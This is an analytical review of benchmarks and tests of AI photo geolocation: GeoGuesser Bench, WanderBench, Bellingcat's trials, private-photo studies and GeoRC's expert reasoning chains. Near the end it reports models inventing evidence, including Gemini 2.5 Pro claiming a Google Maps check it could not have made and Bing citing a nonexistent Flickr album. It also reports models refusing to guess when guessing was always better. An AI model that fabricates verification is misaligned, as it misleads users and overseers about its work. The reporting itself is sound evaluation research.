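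Comparisons between the models are much more reliable because they all saw the same 6,000 photos. Mythos 5's median error was about a quarter of Opus 5's, which Anthropic attributes to better vision and more knowledge of the world. In Anthropic's example, a photo shows a pub called the Stag's Head. Mythos 5 combined the name with other clues and correctly answered Cape Town. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both focused on a better-known pub of that name in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, while Opus 5's reasoning became confused and it answered Melbourne. Both guesses were more than 10,000 km off. One chosen example can't explain a difference across thousands of photos, but it shows why knowing only the most famous place with a certain name can be worse than not recognising the name.

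Kimi K3 has the same median error as Sonnet 5 in the table, but it placed far more photos within 1 km, nearly matching Opus 5. It seems to have recognised many exact places but done worse when it had to estimate a location from general clues.

### How GeoGuesser Bench works

GeoGuesser Bench, by Mao and colleagues, compares models with championship finalists on the same locations. The models explore a copy of Street View with software tools that turn, tilt and zoom the camera or step to the next panorama in a chosen compass direction. Each task starts with the camera level and facing north, but the model receives no image until it uses a tool. The images leave out Google's road labels and address box. Everything runs offline, so the model cannot look up the answer.

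A model can take up to 40 steps, each of which is a single reply that may use several tools. After the last step, the model gets one more turn to answer. The instructions explain the scoring but also allow "I do not know".

The 282 tasks are of three types:

- Precise Localization has 122 tasks, in which the model gives the coordinates of its starting point. Of these, 42 are rounds from the grand finals of the 2023 and 2024 GeoGuessr World Cups. Mao and colleagues chose the other 80 places themselves and call them "Synthetic", although the places are real.
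- Place Naming has 80 tasks, in which the model names the street, city, state or country.
- Navigation Challenge has 80 tasks about something that is not visible at the start. For example, the model may have to find a shop and read its name, or count the third-floor patios of an apartment building.

Mao and colleagues tested 23 models. The table shows average GeoGuessr scores for nine of them in the championship rounds. The "Answered only" averages leave out rounds that scored zero.

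| Model | Championship score | Answered only | Zero scores (of 42) | Place Naming | Navigation Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4,352 | 4,570 | 2 | 60.0% | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4,306 | 4,760 | 4 | 56.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 3,964 | 4,163 | 2 | 42.5% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3,923 | 4,019 | 1 | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,815 | 4,578 | 7 | 62.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2,851 | 4,790 | 17 | 38.8% | 18.8% |
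| Claude Fable 5 | 2,821 | 4,937 | 18 | 62.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 594 | 4,987 | 37 | 47.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 524 | 4,401 | 37 | 33.8% | 17.5% |

### Finalists and models on the same rounds

The better of the two finalists' guesses averaged 4,770 points, equivalent to an error of 70 km. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model, averaged 4,352, equivalent to 207 km. Mao and colleagues call the human figure a reference point rather than a matched comparison.

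The models had more time, with 40 steps to study the scene compared with a finalist's one minute per round. But the finalists placed their guesses on an interactive map, so a player who read a town's name on a sign could find the town and compare the bends in the road with those on the map. A model had to give coordinates from memory, so it could identify the exact village and still lose points.

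Counting only the better guess also raises the human score above what either player achieved. Suppose one finalist scores 4,900 and then 4,200, and the other 4,200 and then 4,900. Each averages 4,550, but the better guesses average 4,900. The real finalists' individual averages therefore cannot exceed 4,770 and are almost certainly lower.

Over half of the remaining gap comes from two rounds in which Opus 4.8 ran out of steps without answering. It averaged 4,570 on the 40 rounds it answered. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 4,760 on the 38 it answered, almost the same as the average of the finalists' better guesses over all 42. Its guesses were usually close, but the four rounds it didn't answer may have been the hardest, so these averages don't show that it is as good as the finalists.

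(The finals were broadcast, so a model could have seen the answers in training; the models did no worse on the 80 unbroadcast places.)

### Why so many tasks went unanswered

Across all 23 models, 45.7% of the attempts at championship rounds scored zero, as did 38.6% of those at the other 80 places. In about a fifth of attempts, the model used all its steps and then gave no answer in the extra turn. In another 19.0% of the championship attempts and 14.6% of the others, it gave up early, usually with "I do not know". Technical errors and missing replies account for the remaining zeros. Giving up is never a good strategy under this scoring, since even a guess on the wrong continent earns a fraction of a point.

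Scoring unanswered places as zero can hide how much a model knows. GPT-5.2 answered only 23 of the 80 places that Mao and colleagues chose. It averaged 4,324 points on those 23 but 1,243 overall, so its overall average reflects its caution more than its knowledge. GPT-5.4 answered all 80 and averaged 4,221. We can't tell from these results which model knows more geography, because GPT-5.2 may have answered only the easy ones.

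Gemini 3 Flash also scored much lower in interactive play, averaging 2,851 points on the championship rounds compared with 4,757 for single photos on the GeoGuessBench leaderboard. The pictures differ, but being able to look around is unlikely to have made the model so much worse at geography. Mao and colleagues also used it in a three-model system, in which Gemini 3 Flash decides what to do next, a small model operates the camera, and a third condenses the history into a short brief. This system averaged 4,737 points on Precise Localization, or 4,686 without the condensed history. Some of the percentages reported for the system don't fit the main test's 80 tasks, so it may have been tested on a slightly different set. Even so, much of Gemini 3 Flash's low score seems to come from how it managed a long series of steps.

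### From countries to streets

Accuracy on Place Naming falls as the question gets more specific. The table gives results for the five models that did best.

| Level asked for | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country (27 tasks) | 85.2% | 88.9% | 88.9% | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| State or province (11 tasks) | 72.7% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
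| City or town (31 tasks) | 48.4% | 58.1% | 41.9% | 51.6% | 45.2% |
| Street (11 tasks) | 36.4% | 45.5% | 27.3% | 36.4% | 27.3% |

The drop in accuracy from countries to streets is too large to be chance, but the differences between models on the street questions could be chance. There were only 11 street tasks, so 45.5% is five correct answers and 27.3% is three. Claude Fable 5's poor result for states also has little to do with geography, because it ran out of steps on all eight state tasks it missed.

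Soil, poles and road markings can all point to Romania, but none of them identifies a particular street, so a model asked for a street name usually has to find a sign. In one failed task, a large Qwen model overlooked blue signage and a crossing that suggested a street sign was nearby, then replied that it did not know. GPT-5.2 answered too early when asked for a street, inferring "Las Vegas Boulevard South" from the skyline and roadside businesses instead of looking further.

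### Locating a place and exploring it

The Navigation Challenge was the hardest type, with a best score of 35.0%. Mao and colleagues found that scores on it had a rank correlation of only 0.39 with scores on Precise Localization. (A value of 1 would mean that both tasks ranked the models in the same order, and 0 that the rankings were unrelated.) With 23 models, this estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to 0.69. GPT-5.4 came third at locating the 80 chosen places but tied for 18th at finding objects, where it stopped after about 11 steps on average. Claude Fable 5 tied for first at finding objects but came only 11th on the championship rounds.

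Mao and colleagues take this as evidence that world knowledge and exploration are largely separate abilities. That may be too strong, because the unanswered tasks distort the comparison. A model that keeps looking for evidence tends to do well at finding objects but can run out of steps before it gives any coordinates, as Claude Fable 5 did in 15 of the 42 championship rounds. Ranking the models by their average score on the places they answered raises the correlation with the Navigation Challenge to about 0.7 for both sets of places. This measure is also flawed because each model answered different places, but much of the apparent separation still seems to come from how models use their steps.

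The error analysis suggests something similar. Mao and colleagues classified the problems in 865 failed attempts by four models as problems with vision or knowledge, with navigation and planning, or with the tools. An attempt could have more than one kind of problem. On Precise Localization, about 80% of the failures involved navigation and planning problems, and only about 15% involved vision or knowledge problems. On the other two types of task, about a third of the failures involved vision or knowledge problems.

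These percentages are less certain than they look. Mao and colleagues write in one passage that people labelled 160 of the attempts and language models labelled the other 705, but in another that five people labelled all 865. It is also unclear how a labeller could tell whether a model that outputs "I do not know" lacked a plan or lacked knowledge, so some gaps in knowledge may have been counted in the larger category.

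### Taking away movement and half the view

Mao and colleagues repeated Precise Localization with 13 of the models, changing one condition at a time. They doubled the number of steps, removed the tools for moving along the road, cut off the top or bottom half of every view, or added web search. These are some of the scores on the championship rounds.

| Model | Original test | 80 steps | No movement | Top half only | Bottom half only | Web search |
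|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4,352 | 4,594 | 4,646 | 4,368 | 4,369 | 4,551 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,815 | 4,407 | 4,100 | 2,212 | 1,403 | 2,388 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 3,138 | 3,520 | 4,249 | 3,061 | 3,093 | 3,544 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2,016 | 3,038 | 2,668 | 2,258 | 718 | 3,999 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,698 | 2,744 | 3,939 | 948 | 938 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 806 | 650 | 578 | 407 | 213 | 835 |

Removing movement raised the scores of 9 of the 13 models on the championship rounds and 10 on the other places, because walking uses up steps. Without it, the average attempt took 12 steps instead of 20, and the share that reached the step limit without an answer fell from 19.1% to 4.5%. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score more than doubled. Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.5-397B were exceptions. Both often refused to guess, and they refused even more without movement.

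Without movement, Opus 4.8 scored 4,646 points, equivalent to an error of about 110 km and only 124 points below the finalists' better guesses. One unanswered round can lower a score by nearly that much. However, all five changes raised its score, including the two that hid half of every picture. Hiding evidence shouldn't help, so the original 4,352 was probably a little low by chance. At the 80 other places, removing movement barely changed Opus 4.8's score (4,556 against 4,550). The most reasonable conclusion is that it gains little from movement, not that movement harms it.

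Opus 4.8 also did not need to see much of the scene. In the championship rounds without movement, it never tilted the camera, and in a typical round it viewed about 31% of the full sphere around it. That is less than three separate views at the normal zoom, which cover about 11% each. One full turn at eye level would cover 49%. Tests with one image therefore leave out less than one might expect, at least when a strong model has to find the general area.

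When Mao and colleagues cropped the views, weaker models' scores fell far more than those of stronger models. On average, Opus 4.8 kept 98% of its original score and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 33%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had already failed to answer most rounds with full views, so its drop does not show that it could not recognise places from half a picture. The models often tilted the camera to see the missing half, which used up more steps, and the share of attempts that ended at the step limit rose to about 30%.

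Web search mainly affected whether models answered. Kimi K2.5 refused to guess in 47 of its 122 attempts without search but only 4 with it, and its championship score nearly doubled. Gemini 3.5 Flash used its steps on searches and scored zero in every championship round.

### WanderBench

*Learning to Wander* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes WanderBench, an earlier test that allows movement. It has 1,047 locations with about 31 linked panoramas each, so a model can move at least ten steps from its starting point. WanderBench has no results from expert players.

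The test's most unusual feature is that models chose the locations. A model described a place of a given difficulty on a given continent, received a satellite view and picked a spot with Street View coverage. It could request more panoramas if the first didn't fit its description. This makes it easy to build a large test, but it only includes places that models could describe, so a village that no model has much information about is unlikely to be included.

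The results suggest that this made the test easier. When the models saw one panorama without moving, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error of 134 km and named the right country for 95.8% of the locations. OpenAI's o3 had an error of 319 km but named the right street slightly more often (52.4% against 49.5%). GPT-4o named the right city 73.0% of the time, compared with 12.0% in Jay and colleagues' test. The extra information in a panorama is unlikely to explain this sixfold difference. Jay and colleagues used single pictures from random points up to 10 km from a city, where the city's name may be almost impossible to work out.

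Zheng and colleagues also propose GeoAoT, a method in which the model alternates between reasoning and actions such as walking towards a landmark, and report that it improves precise localization. Most models in GeoGuesser Bench did better without walking, but that test rewards different things. Walking to a sign can reveal a street's name, which adds almost nothing to the GeoGuessr score on the world map, while a model that keeps walking and never answers loses up to 5,000 points.

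### How close the best models are to the best players

When experts and general models were tested on the same places, the models came close to the experts but did not clearly outperform them. The finalists beat every model on the championship rounds, and in GeoRC, a benchmark built with top players, the best model reached 90% accuracy, compared with 96% for the experts. o3's narrow win over Patterson is weak evidence because the sample is so small. Anthropic's comparison puts general models well ahead of Champions, but the models and the players saw different pictures.

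These results may not contradict each other, because the other tests did not include the strongest models from Anthropic's test. The best general model on the championship rounds was Opus 4.8. On Anthropic's photos, Mythos 5's median error was about a quarter of that of the newer Opus 5. If even part of that advantage carries over to Street View, Mythos 5 could plausibly match the finalists. Radu Casapu, the 2025 world champion, told Georgia Tech in July 2026 that perhaps only a handful of players could still outperform some of the top models. He thought a well-trained model would be a harder opponent than a person because even the best people make mistakes. So far, though, models have been inconsistent in GeoGuesser Bench, where they left some rounds unanswered.

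The best general models are far better than casual players and roughly as good as strong competitive ones. It is still unclear whether any of them is better than the very best players. A study could test this by giving several champions and the newest models the same few hundred still images, with a map and the same time limit, and reporting each player's score separately.

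## Tests on photographs never published online

Most of the pictures in the tests so far, such as Street View scenes and the Flickr photos Anthropic used, were already public, so a model may have been trained on them or on other pictures of the same places. Scott Alexander mostly avoided this problem by using old personal photos that were not online. Open-source investigators, who piece together events from publicly available material, test models more systematically on their own unpublished travel photos. These photos are also a better test for their work than Street View scenes, because footage of a new event often has no older copy online that reveals the location.

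If a photo has never been published online, a model can't locate it by finding a copy, so a correct answer has to come from the picture itself, from what the model knows and, if it can search, from other material about the place. By contrast, CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) describes a trial in which seven chatbots received ten published press photos. Only 14 of 280 answers gave the right location, date and photographer, although a fact-checker could find all three fairly quickly with a reverse image search. Most of the chatbots seemed to describe the photo in words and search for those words, so the trial largely measured how well they could find a copy.

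Tests on unpublished photographs use small, uneven samples. The photos come from wherever the investigators and their friends travel, and in a set of 25, each photo accounts for four percentage points of the score. Once a photo appears as an illustration in an article, it can no longer be used in later tests of this kind, and outsiders can't repeat a test unless the investigators share the photos.

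### Bellingcat's tests in 2023 and 2025

Bellingcat has run the longest series of such tests. For *Can AI Chatbots Be Used for Geolocation?*, Bellingcat fellow Dennis Kovtun tested Microsoft's Bing AI and Google's Bard in 2023. He removed the metadata from the photos, told the chatbots the city and date, and asked for exact coordinates. They did badly even with this help. Bing placed a photo of Edmonton's city hall at a bridge about 1.5 km away, though the photo contains no bridge. Both chatbots named the building only after Kovtun described its pyramid-shaped glass roof.

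For a photo of a street corner in Ottawa, Bing gave coordinates about 200 metres from the right spot. But it already had the correct city, and a guess at the city centre will often be close to where a downtown photo was taken. It also listed camera settings for a file that had no such data and cited a Flickr album that didn't exist.

Willison quotes a comment by Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, that the models had "improved dramatically" by April 2025. That June Bellingcat gave 20 models 25 unpublished travel photos each, 500 tests in all, with Google Lens as a control. According to Osint Club's *Saturday OSINT Special!*, the whole prompt was "Where was this photo taken?" Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and o4-mini-high, beat Lens, but The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* notes that the margin was small and the other models did worse. Lens works best when the same picture is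 already online, so it was at a disadvantage here, and the result doesn't apply to reverse image search in general.

Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* confirms that the winner was o4-mini-high, the setting of o4-mini that reasons longest. A year later, Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, called the winner "GPT 4o-mini", but that is an older and weaker model.

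In August 2025, Bellingcat updated its test to add GPT-5, GPT-5 Thinking, Grok 4 and Google's AI Mode, a search service that runs on a version of Gemini 2.5. It dropped five photos that it had printed in the June article, which left 20. It scored each answer from 0, for no attempt, to 10, for an accurate and specific place such as a neighbourhood or trail. AI Mode ranked first and was the only system to recognise a beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, where a Ferris wheel stands behind the dunes. Most older models had named the right country, and many had picked Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel. GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro both chose France.

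Bellingcat called GPT-5 a considerable downgrade from o4-mini-high. The evidence for this is weak, since the test used only twenty photos, with answers scored out of ten, and GPT-5 Pro was tested on only five of the hardest. But other tests support the finding. On a test set built by the developers of the model GeoVista, GPT-5 named the right city 67.1% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79.0%, according to The Decoder's *GeoVista brings open source AI geolocation to near parity*. Goedecke later found that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were also worse than o3.

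EarthWhere is an exception. With web search, GPT-5 placed more of the benchmark's YouTube pictures within 1 km than o3 or o4-mini did. Those pictures come from public videos, though, and CJR also found GPT-5 better than its predecessors on published photos, partly because it sometimes seemed to run a reverse image search. GPT-5 may have been better at finding pictures online but worse at working out a location from what they show, and a test on published photos could easily miss that difference.

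### The October 2026 round

Postma and Ramalho's third round started from Anthropic's claim that its models were approaching superhuman ability. They collected 52 unpublished photos and made the task harder by choosing more difficult images and requiring each system to give a single set of coordinates. They tested Claude, Grok, Gemini, ChatGPT and Mistral models, the open-weight Kimi, the commercial service GeoSeer, and GeoCLIP, the 2023 system that can only match pictures to coordinates.

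Anthropic's Opus and Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half the photos within 25 km, and several models placed at least ten within 1 km. Postma and Ramalho conclude that models have improved markedly and can sometimes narrow down a location faster than a person, but that none is close to perfect at finding the exact spot. The size of the improvement is hard to judge because both the photos and the scoring had changed since August 2025.

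The small sample also makes the ranking less certain. If a model places 27 of 52 photos within 25 km, its true rate on similar photos could plausibly be between 38% and 65%. A few answers were also missing. GeoSeer refused four photos, Mistral Large 4 refused one, Kimi K2.6 gave no coordinates for one, and Gemini 4 Argon repeatedly timed out on one. If a missing answer counts as zero, it lowers the model's average GeoGuessr score by up to 96 points.

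### The Mean Log Score

The GeoGuessr score changes so little near the target that Bing's answer of a bridge instead of Edmonton's city hall would have earned 4,995 of the 5,000 points, although an investigator may need the exact building. Postma and Ramalho therefore added the Mean Log Score, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives the same credit for every tenfold reduction in distance. A score with this property has the form

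$$L(d) = 100 \cdot \frac{\log_{10} d_{\max} - \log_{10} d}{\log_{10} d_{\max} - \log_{10} d_{\min}}$$

where $d$ is the distance error, $d_{\min}$ is the error that earns full marks and $d_{\max}$ is the error that earns nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that these limits are 10 metres and 10,000 km. There are six factors of ten between them, so each is worth 16.7 points.

| Improvement in the guess | Gain in GeoGuessr score | Gain in log score |
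|---|---|---|
| 5,000 km → 500 km | 3,401 | 16.7 |
| 500 km → 50 km | 1,259 | 16.7 |
| 5 km → 500 m | 15 | 16.7 |

The two scores can rank models in opposite orders. For example, model X might locate two of four photos almost exactly and miss the other two badly, while model Y is 100 km off on all four.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Errors (km) | 0.1, 0.1, 3,000, 3,000 | 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| Average GeoGuessr score | 2,834 | 4,676 |
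| Average log score | 46.0 | 33.3 |

Y does much better on the GeoGuessr score because it never makes a very bad guess, but X does better on the log score because its two good guesses are a thousand times closer than Y's. Comparing average logarithms is equivalent to comparing the geometric means of the errors, which are 17 km for X and 100 km for Y. The choice of limits doesn't affect this order as long as every error falls between them.

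X would probably be more useful to an investigator who can check each guess against satellite images. Two of its guesses need almost no further searching, whereas each of Y's leaves a circle of more than 31,000 square kilometres to search. Y is the better choice for someone who only wants to know the country. The log score can also reward precision that has little meaning. Improving from 100 metres to 10 counts as much as improving from 1,000 km to 100, although a phone's GPS reading can be several metres off and a model may give the position of the building instead of the camera.

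### Di Gisi and colleagues' private photographs

In *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation* (2026), Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues tested nine models on private photos that they or people they knew had taken in 13 European countries and Mexico. They counted an answer as "exact" if it named the right city or place, a looser standard than the word suggests. They also measured how many answers fell within 50 km of the correct location and how many named the right country.

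The main aim was to compare four prompts without solved examples. The plain prompt requests only the name of the location. The chain-of-thought prompt instructs the model to describe the scene, infer the climate, look for cultural hints and narrow down the options in writing. The ReAct prompt instructs it to alternate between observations and deductions. The "answer only" prompt adds "Let's think step by step" to the plain prompt but still allows only the location as a reply. The table shows exact accuracy for six of the models, with country accuracy under the plain prompt in the last column.

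| Model | Plain | Chain of thought | ReAct | Step by step, answer only | Country, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66% | 63% | 61% | 66% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 66% | 63% | 63% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 49% | 46% | 63% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 41% | 37% | 34% | 51% | 83% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 27% | 24% | 24% | 32% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 15% | 12% | 17% | 76% |

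Di Gisi and colleagues describe a set of 100 photos, but their scores are probably based on only 41. Of the 108 percentages they report, 105 match a whole number of photos out of 41, and the other three are all 58%, which is 24 out of 41 rounded down. Scores from 100 photos would almost certainly include many other values. They say they removed a substantial number of photos for privacy reasons, which could explain the difference.

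If so, the difference between 63% and 66% is one photo, and LLaMA 4 Maverick's improvement from 27% to 32% is two. The pattern across all nine models is a little more reliable. Country accuracy averaged about 77% with both prompts that allow only a location and 71% to 72% with both that require written reasoning. Gemma 3 4B accounts for much of that gap, since its accuracy fell from 76% to 49% with chain of thought.

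Di Gisi and colleagues argue that a model does best when it reasons internally, because reasoning helps but writing it out introduces errors. This explanation could apply to models that generate hidden reasoning before they reply. It is less convincing for LLaMA 4 Maverick, which has no such stage and so has nowhere to work through the steps if it may print only a place name. Long replies may also be harder to mark, because they can mention several places before settling on one. The results do agree with Goedecke's and with Zhang and Wang's in showing that telling a model how to study a picture does little for its accuracy.

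A photo of Marzamemi, a village in Sicily, shows how written reasoning can go wrong when the clues fit much of the Mediterranean coast. With the chain-of-thought prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the flat roofs, palm trees and warm light as signs of the eastern Mediterranean and answered Tyre, Lebanon. With ReAct, it mistook a red building on an islet for a Greek chapel and answered Crete.

Private photos can also show famous places. One picture in the set shows the twin beaches of Porto Timoni on Corfu, and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised them with both reasoning prompts. Its training data could well have included many other photos of the same view, though not this one.

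### The Paper's ten photographs

*明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (The Paper [澎湃新闻], 2026) describes a test, also prompted by Anthropic's claim, that the Chinese outlet's fact-checkers ran in November. They used ten photos from staff members' phones, one each from Sweden, South Korea, Egypt, Spain, Kenya, the United States, Chile, the Gambia, Russia and Thailand. They removed the coordinates from the files and gave every system the same prompt once.

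Four of the systems were general chatbots: the free versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Gemini (running Gemini 3) and ByteDance's Doubao, plus DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with search. The other two were GeoSeer and Geo-sleuth, an open-source tool that combines a language model with map data, satellite images and street photos.

ChatGPT had the lowest median error, 0.39 km, followed by Geo-sleuth with 0.63 km. Each placed six photos within 1 km and seven within 25 km. GeoSeer and Doubao were less precise on most photos, but they had the highest total GeoGuessr scores because they avoided very bad guesses.

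The Paper compares ChatGPT's median error with the 151 km of GeoGuessr's Champion Division and finds ChatGPT far better. With ten photos, that comparison is nearly meaningless. The median is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth smallest errors, so a system that places six photos within 1 km has a median below 1 km however badly it does on the other four. Gemini placed five photos within 25 km and had a median of 259 km, so its sixth-best guess must have been about 500 km off. If that one guess had been within 25 km, Gemini's median would also have been well below 151 km. The Paper warns that ten photos and a single run aren't enough to determine how good the systems are.

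The fact-checkers had also rated each photo's difficulty in advance. They considered a street beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles the easiest, because the photo shows a bus stop sign and a landmark. It ranked only seventh by the systems' combined score, mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan. The systems did best on a photo from Spain rated moderately difficult, which all six located within 1 km. With only six systems, one wrong answer can decide a photo's rank, but Jay and colleagues found a similarly weak relationship between human and model errors on a much larger set.

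Some of the systems clearly relied on more than stored knowledge. For a seaside photo from Chile, ChatGPT identified a pier and then found a 2023 Chilean government decree that mentions a pier, promenade and boathouse at Bahía Porvenir. This was good investigative work, but it meant the test measured document search as well as knowledge of Chile.

### Agreement with the larger benchmarks

Models still do well on photos they cannot have seen. In October's round, guesses for ten of the 52 photos (19%) were within 1 km, close to the 18% that Anthropic reports for Opus 5 on 6,000 public photos. The October figure would probably be much lower if the models succeeded on public photos mostly by remembering them. However, the set is small and the photos differ in difficulty, so memory could still add several percentage points to scores on public sets.

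The October results look much worse than those in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025), which covers 25 models and four public datasets. That paper reports 61% accuracy on pictures that resemble social media posts, but poor results on ordinary street scenes. Postma and Ramalho deliberately chose hard photos, while people often post pictures of recognisable places, so the choice of subject could explain most of the gap. The models may also have seen the public pictures in training, which may explain some of it.

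Accuracy also varies between sets of unpublished photos. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country for 97% of the photos that Li and colleagues took themselves, but for only 85% of the photos in Di Gisi and colleagues' set. The model could not have memorized either set, so the difference must come mainly from the choice of photos, the prompts and chance.

Model rankings are the least consistent result across these tests. According to Osint Club, Gemini and Claude often named nothing more specific than the continent in June 2025, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro led both IMAGEO-Bench and EarthWhere later that year. Those benchmarks asked for specific answers, whereas Bellingcat's short question allowed a cautious answer such as a region. The two tests from late 2026 also produced different rankings. GeoSeer had the highest total in The Paper's test, but Postma and Ramalho don't single it out as one of the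 best systems. Gemini did much better in their test than in The Paper's, partly because they used the new Gemini 4 Argon, while The Paper used the free service, which still ran Gemini 3.

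## Whether correct guesses rest on evidence in the image

A model can locate even an unpublished photo correctly for reasons that have little to do with geographic knowledge. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025), a study of photos from South Korea, found that some smaller models beat larger ones at guessing within 20 km because they answered "Seoul" so often. To work out a location as a skilled player does, a model has to see a clue, know which places have it, combine it with other clues and choose an answer. Road markings and bollards show how each step can fail.

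*GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian road with barely visible long dashes along its edge. An expert player spotted them and knew that Sweden uses short ones, but the models didn't mention them. In another scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a white roadside post with an orange reflector as the standard German design and answered Germany, but the road was in Czechia.

Combining clues is a separate skill from knowing what each one indicates. One scene has double yellow centre lines, which are common in the Americas, and wooden poles in a style typical of the United States and Canada. It also has plain round concrete poles like those in some European countries. The expert chose Argentina because it has all three. A model could know all of this and still answer "United States" if it considered only the yellow lines and the wooden poles.

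Finally, a model may correctly link a bollard to both Germany and Czechia and reply only "Central Europe". The prompt strongly affects whether a model names a specific place. In Zhang and Wang's experiments, 43.6% of replies named no building when the prompt allowed this, but only 1.6% did when the prompt required a building.

Country accuracy combines all these steps. The error analysis in GeoGuesser Bench doesn't fully separate them either, because it groups vision and knowledge problems into one category.

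### Expert reasoning chains in GeoRC

GeoRC tests whether models can name the evidence for a guess. Three of its authors, 2025 world champion Radu Casapu and Champion Division players Joshua Diao and Tejas Santanam, wrote 800 reasoning chains for 500 GeoGuessr scenes. All three explained the same 150 scenes, and they divided the other 350 among themselves. Their guidelines were to follow their actual train of thought and to describe clues so that a non-expert could check them. For example, "this is an Austria bollard" was too vague. It was better to describe a short bollard with a vertical reflector and a black cap, and to add that former Yugoslav countries also have it.

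An automated judge, the small language model Qwen3-4B, compares each model's chain with an expert's. It sees only the text. Let $C$ be the model's chain, with points $c_1,\dots,c_m$, and let $E$ be the expert's, with points $e_1,\dots,e_n$. The judge gives each point a similarity $s$ from 0 to 100 to the whole of the other chain, and the scores are

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s(c_i, E), \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s(e_j, C), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

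Precision, $P$, measures how much of the model's evidence the expert also cites. Recall, $R$, measures how much of the expert's evidence the model covers. F1 is high only if both are high. The judge gives credit only when both chains cite the same kind of evidence, so naming the same country earns no credit.

In an example that an expert graded by hand, the expert's and the model's reasoning chains both mention a basketball hoop, coconut palms and concrete-block walls as signs of the Philippines. Only the expert used the flat terrain and the season. The model added the appearance of the motorcyclists and the "general atmosphere" of a provincial road. The model's precision was 40.6, its recall 36.4 and its F1 38.4.

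The table shows the average scores. The F1 column is the average of the individual chains' F1 scores, so it can't be calculated exactly from the precision and recall columns.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Country accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 55.1 | 65.4 | 56.7 | 90.0–97.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 | 43.7 | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 44.1 | 43.4 | 91.2% |
| GPT-5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 42.3 | 88.4% |
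| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.2 | 38.2 | 40.2 | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.0 | 48.3 | 29.1 | 69.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.6 | 35.6 | 25.2 | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 22.3 | 36.9 | 24.0 | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.8 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 64.4% |
| Text-only baseline | 27.9 | 20.1 | 18.1 | – |

The experts score only 56.7 against one another because they pick different clues, so a model could give an excellent explanation and still score far below 100. The text-only baseline, a language model given the country and city but not the image, had to invent a plausible explanation and scored 18.1. An expert's explanation of a different scene scored 1.9.

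Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country slightly more often than the least accurate expert. This comparison is approximate because the experts' percentages appear to be based on the 150 shared scenes and the models' on all 500. The gap in explanations is clearer, since even GPT-4.1 scored 13 points below the experts.

The small open models named the right country for 58% to 69% of the scenes, so they must have got a lot of information from the images, even if little of it appeared in their explanations. Talreja and colleagues conclude that these models extract so little from the images that they do about as well as a model given no image. That can't be right in general, because the model without an image was given the location, whereas the small models had to work it out.

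Among the large models, too, the one that scored highest on explanations was the least accurate. GPT-4.1 had the highest F1 but was at least ten points less accurate than the other three in the table.

### How far to trust the judge

The researchers compared the judge's scores with human grades for 225 pairs of chains. The judge's scores differed from the human grades by about 12 points on average and correlated with them at 0.69. The experts didn't agree perfectly with one another either. A second kind of judge, which also saw the image, did worse. It was off by 24 points on the models' chains, and its overall correlation with the human grades was 0.50.

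With errors this large, the score for a single chain means little. But the judge's scores were neither too high nor too low on average, so most of the error should cancel out over 800 comparisons. The gap between experts and models is therefore probably real, though some of it may exist because the experts followed shared guidelines, which the models never received, and so wrote their chains in similar ways.

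The judge also can't check whether a clue is in the image. A model gets credit for inventing a coconut palm if the expert mentioned one, but no credit for a real clue that the expert left out. F1 therefore measures agreement with an expert, and only indirectly measures honesty or the evidence the model used.

### Invented evidence

Talreja and colleagues found several kinds of error in the low-scoring chains. One is misattribution, in which a model links a clue to one country although others have it too, as with the German bollard. Models also invented details. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a distant industrial complex in India as a particular sugar factory in Nag Hammadi, Egypt. Some models described checks they couldn't have made. For a scene in Ukraine, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country but wrote that a Google Maps search had confirmed the exact village, although it had no tools. Other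 statements were true but useless, such as Llama's remark that a blue sky with white clouds fits the climate of Victoria, Australia.

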